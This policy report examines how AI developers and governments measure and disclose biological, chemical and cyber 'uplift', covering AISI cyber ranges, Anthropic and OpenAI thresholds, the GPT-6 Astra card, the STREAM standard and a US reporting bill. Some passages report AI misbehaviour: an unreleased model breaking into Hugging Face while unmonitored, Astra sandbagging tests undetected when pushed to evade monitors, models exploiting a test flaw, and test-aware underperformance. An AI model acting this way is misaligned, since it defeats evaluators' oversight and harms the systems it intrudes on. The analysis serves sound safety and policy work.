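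Some exercises include an estimate of how much time a model saves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. With eight-hour days, 15 working days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times as long as the teams had. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that a model can save a lot of time on work that would still fail.

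Developers then have to decide from this evidence whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic finds it hard to say confidently whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, so it assumes the model does and adds safeguards. It judges that the model does not cross CB-2, mainly because reviewers found its original ideas weak and its strategic judgement poor.

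*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the CB-2 finding but objects that it depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The finding for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, depended partly on this one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that ruled out CB-2. Comparing each model with the last is sensible if the first judgement was right and the steps are small. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but doubts that this method would catch the model that finally does, and wants Anthropic to specify what result would count as crossing the threshold.

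A model can also provide a lot of uplift without crossing a threshold. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but said that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". If developers had to report only crossed thresholds, they could leave out that finding.

### Cyber tests

In cybersecurity, testers can let a model carry out the whole task because the work happens on a computer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained problems in which they must find and exploit a weakness, and labels each problem with the time a human expert needs. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rates to calculate the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

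In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

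The test is now largely too easy for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, because without the limit models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Its published figures are therefore good for comparing models, but they understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

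AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Testers can record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes, so they can compare models even when none of them finishes. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview finished this range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

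These results are from the spring, and developers have released stronger models since. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card.

### From uplift to the cost of an attack

A trial can show how much a model helps people attack networks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, for example, randomly divided 157 people into groups with and without AI. But the uplift ratio becomes hard to interpret once an agent can carry out an attack by itself. The ratio is infinite for a beginner who could never have done it alone, and close to 1 for a professional who would have succeeded anyway, even if the agent lets that professional attack fifty companies in the time one used to take.

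A more useful question is how much it costs to have the attack done. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying until one works will pay on average:

Expected cost = c / p

An attacker needs about 1.7 attempts on average with a model that succeeds 6 times in 10, and about 3.3 with one that succeeds 3 times in 10. Suppose, using invented prices, that each attempt costs $1,000 and a human expert charges $150 an hour for 20 hours' work. A successful attack then costs about $1,700 with the first model, about $3,300 with the second, and $3,000 with the expert. Both models can do the job, but only the first is cheaper than hiring the expert.

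The formula assumes that the only consequence of a failed attempt is having to try again. That is true on AISI's ranges, which AISI acknowledges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the security team and make the next one less likely to work, so the true cost would be higher.

The cost of an attack determines which victims are worth attacking. A criminal who expects to gain $2,000 from a small business won't spend $3,000 to attack it, but would spend $500. Anthropic writes in its threat intelligence report that automation lowers the attacker's costs while leaving the possible gains much the same, so targets that were once marginal become worthwhile.

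The cost of an attack can also fall without a new frontier model. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's cyber tasks at a fraction of the cost. A developer's report on the cost of an attack would therefore go out of date even if the developer's own model never changed.

Cost should not replace uplift entirely, though. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic investigated, a human directed every step. People also still chose the targets and decided how to profit from what they stole. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, testing the agent alone would not have shown how far people could get with it.

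### Why scores can be too high or too low

The best evidence that proxy tests can overstate uplift comes from the Active Site trial in biology. When the trial began, o3 had already scored about twice the expert average on the virology test, yet access to the leading models did not raise the novices' completion rate in the laboratory. Cyber tests avoid the problem of physical work, but AISI's ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold in the network. AISI does not claim to know how its results carry over to well-defended systems.

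Scores can also be too low, often because the testers gave the model too few resources. In one of Anthropic's tests for CB-2, models design RNA sequences with a limit of one million tokens, while the people they compete against get two to three hours. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates, from token prices and researchers' wages, that the humans had two to ten times the resources. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Scores also depend on which version of a model is tested. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI first tested did not finish both ranges, but a newer version did.

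Refusals also distort scores. On a SecureBio test about especially dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make Opus 4 look incapable, while leaving them out would base its score on the few questions it answered, which may not be typical. Developers can work around this by testing a "helpful-only" version, trained to refuse much less, but Anthropic found that even this version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed.

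A model can refuse a request and still help with it. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave an answer that met many of the criteria for the original request. A tester who only counted refusals would have recorded less help than the model gave.

A harder problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested, since test questions often look artificial. It could then perform below its ability, perhaps because it was trained to be careful in such situations, and testers could mistake this for a lack of ability. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being graded, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Comparing results on several versions of a task, some closer to ordinary use, would help to show whether the model performs differently when a task looks like a test.

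Regulators can't assume that these errors cancel out, because the gap between written tests and laboratory work depends on the task, while underestimates depend mostly on how hard the testers tried. A regulator needs to know the budget, the tools and the number of refusals before treating a low score as reassuring.

### What observed misuse can show

Developers can also look at what people do with their models. Anthropic's threat intelligence report describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage to fake dating apps. The company defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This differs from a trial, which measures what people are able to do.

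One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Anthropic believes that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. A group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. These were attacks on real organisations, so they provide evidence that AISI's undefended ranges cannot provide.

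Anthropic can see what the activist did with Claude, but there is no control group, so it has to estimate what the same person would have done without Claude or with another company's model. Its comparison with the past comes closer to measuring total uplift than marginal uplift. In one of the biology cases, a platform serving researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Because those users already had the other model as part of their baseline, the marginal uplift from Claude may have been small.

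The number of cases is even less informative. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", so nobody can calculate a rate from them. If next year's report has twice as many, the cause could be more misuse, more users or better detection. A fall could mean that the safeguards worked, or that attackers had learned to hide or had moved to models that nobody monitors. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, the sample also leaves out Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

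Attempts at misuse also often achieve little, but a count of cases would still include them. Most of the content that Anthropic found in covert influence campaigns drew little or no genuine engagement. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, and the rocket's test launch appears to have failed.

Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in the five biology cases intended harm, and much of the work could equally serve medicine. One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, and the company judged that the uplift was mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. That probably saved the applicant a lot of time, but it doesn't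 show that the research became more likely to succeed.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, the closest it comes to reporting a rate. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company treats the biology cases as evidence that state-linked researchers want its models for work with dangerous potential and routinely evade its controls to get them, but not as evidence of an imminent biological threat. That seems fair. Governments can learn from cases like these who is seeking help and with what, which they can't learn from any benchmark. Researchers could also use the cases to choose more realistic tasks for the next trial.

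## What developers already disclose in model cards and safety frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks and model cards already include many of the results that a reporting law would require. Developers mostly choose the wording themselves, and legislators have borrowed from it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

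### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI worry about similar dangers but define them differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains the two weapons thresholds that Anthropic's cards call CB-1 and CB-2. To reach the higher one, which covers new weapons, a model must be able to replace specialists of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. It must do this for a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and the weapon must be capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19.

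OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, quotes the High thresholds in full.

| Threshold | Key words | Actor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
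| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help" | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | None stated |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
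| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | "uplift an expert", or complete the whole job unaided | An expert, or nobody | None stated in OpenAI's latest summary |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" | None | None |

The companies that state a date for their baseline choose one in the past. This stops a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because a rival already gives the same help. OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so uplift measured against it is close to total uplift. Anthropic's includes the chatbots of 2023, so the result falls between total and marginal uplift.

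A baseline fixed at 2021 gets harder to test against every year. Researchers would need a control group that uses only the tools available in 2021, and keeping AI out of a control group is already difficult. Nearly every new frontier model will also outperform those tools, so a government will learn less and less from hearing that a model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do, not by how much it helps a user. That makes sense for a model that can carry out an attack by itself, but it means OpenAI can rate a model Critical without measuring that help. Anthropic runs and publishes cyber tests, but its policy has no cyber threshold, so no score would commit it to a particular response.

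Both companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for California and EU law. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and that other documents cover the statutory definitions. Readers may therefore have to check a finding against two sets of rules to know whether it matters.

### Commitments that have weakened

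In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delaying only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a very capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

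The argument about competition is reasonable, but the change makes the thresholds less useful to outsiders. Under the old policy, a reader could look up what had to happen when a model crossed a threshold. Now Anthropic promises not to weaken its current protections, and beyond that mostly recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety.

The list of threats has become shorter too. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift CBRN weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. Its current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons and don't mention state programmes. OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, criticises the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework for downgrading or excluding key risk areas. Neither company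 now has a threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models' marginal risk is low, meaning that they add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If it relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the analysis. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

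Anthropic publishes this analysis in Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and state whether Anthropic believes those models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic may remove sensitive passages but must disclose doing so. It must get an outside review only if a report both covers a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research and is redacted so heavily that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. Crossing both weapons thresholds would not by itself require a review, although the trust can ask for one.

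OpenAI is also changing its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such underestimates are a problem for any framework in which the developer uses its own estimate of a model's abilities to decide how closely to monitor it.

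OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises a broader approach than the company's current framework. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a way to codify safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and meanwhile it rated its next big model under the old thresholds.

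### The GPT-6 Astra card on biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, rates the model High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

The High rating depends mainly on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI compares each score with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts did. Because Astra refuses some questions, OpenAI also reports an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

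| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result of the tacit knowledge test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to get 10 of those 16 questions right to reach the 80% threshold, so it might or might not have passed if it had answered everything. OpenAI deliberately uses the upper bound, which is sensible for a safety decision. But it warns that Astra refuses more than earlier models on some tests, and that the large jumps in some reported scores come mostly from these extra refusals, not from greater ability. A plot of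 the adjusted scores over time would therefore overstate the growth in dangerous capability.

OpenAI concludes that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds and should "precautionarily" count as High. It adds that two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, and it is considering retiring them. Astra would then have passed one of the two remaining tests.

The threshold also concerns how much a novice gains compared with the tools of 2021, but none of the four tests involves a novice or those tools. OpenAI connects the tests to the threshold by hypothesizing that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things stopping novices, so a model that troubleshoots as well as experts could help them. In the card, OpenAI mentions "previous wet-lab uplift studies" and says further ones may change the conclusion, but it reports no new trial with people. OpenAI's 2024 card for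 GPT-4o did report how much that model improved experts' and novices' answers to questions relevant to creating a biological threat.

For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of real experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects what it does. Three are new and use unpublished data, so Astra cannot have memorised the answers. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. On the protein test, it scored 0.40, up from 0.30 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the threshold of 0.60. On two of the others, it did about as well as Sol.

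For the three new tests, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts as well as its own staff. It calls the Critical thresholds preliminary and says they were difficult to set. These figures are therefore better for seeing whether models are improving than for deciding when one becomes dangerous.

The card discloses problems with two older tests that OpenAI is retiring. In one, a model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct, but the test was meant to hide that from the model. Some interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test software. A model that guessed on that basis would score about 20%, two-thirds of the 30% threshold. Outsiders could not have discovered this flaw from the score.

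Astra scored zero on that test. In an adversarial exercise where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than Sol, but the judgement that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on low scores, so evidence that it can fake them undetected makes that judgement somewhat less secure.

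OpenAI also had SecureBio test pre-release versions with the production filters switched off. Astra got the highest virology score SecureBio had seen, but scored 61.6% on a test of rare specialist knowledge, below Sol's 67.6%. On a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, Astra produced the first answer to get full marks, though reviewers doubted that it would work in practice. Its average on that test was 0.728, compared with Sol's 0.726. A government would want both results, because the perfect score alone could suggest a larger improvement than the average does.

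### The card on cyberattacks

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. The August notice was prompt and close to what a duty to report dangerous capabilities would require, but it contained no test results, so outsiders had to wait 27 days for figures they could examine.

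The main evidence comes from exercises in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and developed a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

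Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But none of Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets worked, and both models failed all seven of the hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges went unsolved.

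One route to the Critical rating requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes two such successes in detail, and the outside tester found none against targets it considered fully hardened. The companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI withholds the product names and configurations because the flaws may still be unpatched, which is a good reason, but readers can't check the card's most important finding without them. If OpenAI misjudged the rating, it was probably too cautious.

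Several of the automated tests are now too easy to measure further gains. Astra scored 100% on one that asks models to turn known flaws into attacks, though OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given but exploited a different one it had memorized. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends, and Astra again did much better than Sol. On a new internal test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for Sol.

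Irregular also estimates that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of Sol's, assuming both models have the same price per token. That may be the most useful figure in the card for a government trying to judge which attackers will benefit.

### Results with and without safeguards

OpenAI ran many of its tests without the filters that protect the public product, and for some of the biology tests it also used a helpful-only version of Astra. The card separately reports how well the model resists jailbreaks. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in the cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol.

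A refusal rate like this can mislead because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be roughly 60%. But real attempts aren't independent, the test prompts are unusually hard, and the public product has additional filters. OpenAI recognises the problem and runs another test, which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

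These figures show how capable the model is when it complies with requests and how often it refuses, but not how much uplift it provides with safeguards on. Estimating how much a determined novice would gain from the product on sale would require a trial in which people use that product.

### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI and Anthropic use the same virology test with different thresholds. Anthropic treats the average expert score of 22.1% as notable, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Both companies' current models score far above both thresholds, so the difference no longer affects any decision.

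The same model can get different scores depending on how refusals are counted. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.8% on the virology test, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and excluded refused questions, which gave 57.8%. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's figures would give about 60%. The 58% that Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5.1 is therefore above some of Astra's scores and below others.

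The companies also publish different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's recent cards include expert red teaming with numerical ratings and small exercises with people, such as the virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Astra's card has more tests with a clear expert comparison and more detail about refusals. Neither card gives an uplift ratio for novices in laboratory work, although both companies' lower thresholds concern people with only basic training.

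Both companies also assign ratings as a precaution. When OpenAI first treated a product as High for biology in 2025, it acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it did not have definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices. Anthropic likewise assumes that Mythos 5.1 crosses its lower threshold because the company cannot confidently rule this out. Acting early is prudent, but it means that a rating combines a finding about the model with a decision about how to handle uncertainty. If a law required developers to report only the rating, a government could not tell whether a developer had strong evidence of uplift or was merely unable to rule it out.

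Outsiders can provide much of the useful evidence about open-weight models, as they did for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This makes open models easier to audit than closed ones, but the results come after release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

Model cards can also change after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three dates in September, and the revisions included corrected scores on a health test. It also changed how it scores one of the cyber tests, which slightly raises the results compared with Sol's original card. OpenAI discloses these changes and warns against comparing figures across cards, but anyone who quotes a score still needs to say which version it came from.

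### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is an attempt to make such reports easier to judge. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It consists of a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, with model answers and a three-page template. Developers can use it to write a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one. The questions fall into six groups:

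- threat relevance: which danger the test concerns, what result would rule it in or out, and an example question;
- construction and grading: how many questions there are, who or what marks the answers, and how often the markers agree;
- elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers tried to get the best from it;
- performance: the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions;
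- baseline: who the human participants were, how the developer recruited them, and how they did, or why there was no human comparison;
- interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, predictions for future models, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

When publishing an answer could help an attacker, *STREAM* recommends giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. This seems a good fit for OpenAI's browser exercise, where an outsider could confirm that the target was hardened without naming it.

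The standard addresses gaps that its developers and earlier researchers found in published model cards. Some companies claimed that a model beat the "human average" without saying which humans they meant, or gave no human comparison. Some tested models only with safeguards on. Readers often could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or weak testing.

Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting good answers, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk of serious underestimates was low, but readers who saw only the scores could not have judged that for themselves.

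*STREAM* also includes a complaint about altered tests. OpenAI had rewritten a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols as an open-ended one, which made it more realistic but harder for outsiders to follow without documentation. OpenAI still uses this test in Astra's card, but now explains the change, gives the number of questions and describes the 19 scientists who set the expert baseline.

The card's biology section covers only some of the checklist's other questions. OpenAI states what each test is for, how many questions it has and which score would be worrying. But in its discussion, OpenAI gives no margins of error for the four High tests, doesn't explain who or what marks the open-ended answers, and makes no prediction about the next model.

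The missing margins matter because some of these tests are short. If the questions are a random sample of those OpenAI might have asked, and p is the share answered correctly, the 95% margin of error for n questions is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin on the virology test is about 5 percentage points either way, so the gap between Astra's 55.8% and Mythos 5.1's 58% could easily be due to chance. The margin on the 60-question tacit knowledge test is about 12 points. On the test that Astra failed, its adjusted score of 45.4% has a margin of about 9 points, so the top of its range is just above the 54% threshold.

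The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI's threshold for unpublished protocols is the 80th percentile of only 12 scientists' scores, so it depends largely on how the third- or fourth-best scientist scored. Testing 12 different scientists might have moved it by several points.

*STREAM* grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could answer every question about a saturated test and still provide little evidence about uplift. The checklist is designed for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance for human trials. It does not yet cover cyber tests, although *STREAM* expects that extending it to them would be fairly easy. The checklist is a good starting point for deciding what a law on uplift should make developers disclose about proxy tests, but legislators would still have to require human trials.

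Outside assessors may fill some of the gaps. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The listed subjects do not include how much a model helps a novice.

The table below summarises disclosure at the two companies.

| Subject | What the companies disclose | What is usually missing | What readers cannot reproduce or compare |
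|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The wording, and often the actor | A numerical level of uplift, and sometimes a baseline | Ratings from different companies, or precautionary ratings and firm findings |
| Biology tests | Scores, number of questions, expert results | Margins of error and grading details | Private tests, and scores that treat refusals differently |
| Trials with people | Small exercises at Anthropic; a reference to earlier studies in Astra's card | Large trials of current models with novices | Uplift from one company's model and another's |
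| Cyber tests | Success rates, hours taken, some relative costs | Names and settings of the real targets | The exercises behind Astra's Critical rating |
| Safeguards | Refusal rates and jailbreak tests | Uplift for people using the public product | Company jailbreak tests built from private prompts |
| Outside tests | Summaries from SecureBio and Irregular | Full results and access to the tested versions | Results from pre-release or helpful-only models |

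## Duties to notify the government when a dangerous capability is found

The government usually sees a model card at the same time as everyone else, when the model goes on sale. Under a duty to notify, a developer would have to tell the government privately, soon after learning that a model can do something dangerous. The Biden administration began building such a reporting system in 2023. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require faster reports. The bill's clause on weapons uses the word "uplift".

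### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report what models they were training or planned to train, the results of their red-team tests, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to prepare for national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the companies a mandatory survey in January 2024.

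That September, BIS proposed a rule to collect the reports regularly from anyone in the United States who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computational operations or acquired a computing cluster above a set size (Federal Register, 2024). BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded these thresholds and almost no model then in use had needed that much computing power.

Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days for any follow-up. The questions would have had to cover red-team results and what the company had done in response. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) gives two examples of what red-team tests look for: whether a model can assist in cyberattacks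 and whether it can lower the barriers for non-experts to develop CBRN weapons.

The second example is close to a definition of uplift. It specifies an actor, the non-expert, and implies a baseline, since a barrier can only be lower than it was before. The rule did not specify which tools the non-expert already had. A model could count as dangerous under the rule even if the developer had added safeguards to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities.

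The proposed rule's main weakness was that it made reports due on fixed dates, whereas the 2023 order, according to Insurance Journal, required developers to share safety test results with the government before release. Suppose a company answered BIS's questions on 15 May and discovered a dangerous capability the next day. Its next notification was due on 15 July, and even if BIS replied with questions that day, the company had until 14 August to answer. It could have withheld the discovery for 90 days and released the model in the meantime. The rule also required companies to report test results without requiring them to run any tests.

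The quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, listed the rule as not yet final in mid-November 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order, and with it the instruction to BIS that the rule was meant to carry out.

### Which developers and findings Moran's bill covers

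Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a report within seven days of a discovery. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers those thresholds cover. A company that modifies someone else's model could also be covered if its changes push the model over a threshold.

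In setting the thresholds, Commerce would have to give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities the bill makes reportable. This is somewhat circular, because Commerce would need to know which models are dangerous before it could require anyone to tell it. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the 2024 rule, would avoid this problem and make it easier to cover models still in training. If Commerce instead designated models by name, a developer might have no duty to report on a model Commerce had never heard of, even though a warning would be most useful in that case.

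The bill's reportable "activity" includes events, such as a model's attempts to evade human control and the theft of model weights. It also includes capabilities that could help with cyberattacks, capabilities that provide uplift towards weapons, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research. A further clause covers near misses, and Commerce could add other categories by regulation.

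### The weapons clause

For the weapons clause to apply, the model's capabilities must be ones that "could materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. "Could" means that nobody has to have misused the model, and "accelerate" means that saving time can be enough. The bill has a five-part definition of artificial intelligence but doesn't define "materially" or "uplift", so it leaves open how much help is material.

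The clause covers more kinds of weapons than the developers' own frameworks do, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing ratings would be little help in deciding whether to report a finding about nuclear, radiological or explosive weapons.

The help must also come from "providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities". These actors could be novices, trained scientists who lack one skill, or governments without a weapons programme. The clause is therefore broader than OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns novices, and it might cover the state programmes that Anthropic's current thresholds leave out.

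The word "otherwise" in the clause sets the baseline, but it could mean "without this model" or "without any AI model". Under the first reading, the clause covers something like marginal uplift, so a developer whose model only matches a rival's would have nothing to report. The government would hear from the first company to reach each new level of danger and perhaps from nobody after that. This would limit the number of reports, but the second company might have much weaker safeguards or let anyone download its model. Under the second reading, the clause covers total uplift, and developers would probably have to report most new frontier models.

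The last condition is that this happens "at a scale, speed, or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks" to national security or public safety. It is unclear what this phrase modifies. Suppose a chemist could already make a weapon in a year, and a model cuts that to a month. If the phrase describes what the actor would otherwise lack, the chemist qualifies, because they could not have worked that fast without the model. The chemist does not qualify if the phrase describes only the resulting danger, because they could already make the weapon. The first interpretation seems better, since a model can only "accelerate" the work of someone who could have done it anyway, but a developer that preferred not to report could defend the second.

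The clause sets no numerical threshold for "serious risks" either. It could therefore apply to much smaller harms than definitions of catastrophic risk in other bills, which often start at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### The cyber clause

The cyber clause likewise covers capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate harm, in this case attacks on important software, widely used digital infrastructure, industrial systems or critical infrastructure. It has the same test of scale, speed and sophistication. But it doesn't mention uplift, specify who the attacker is, or require a comparison with what the attacker could have done without the model.

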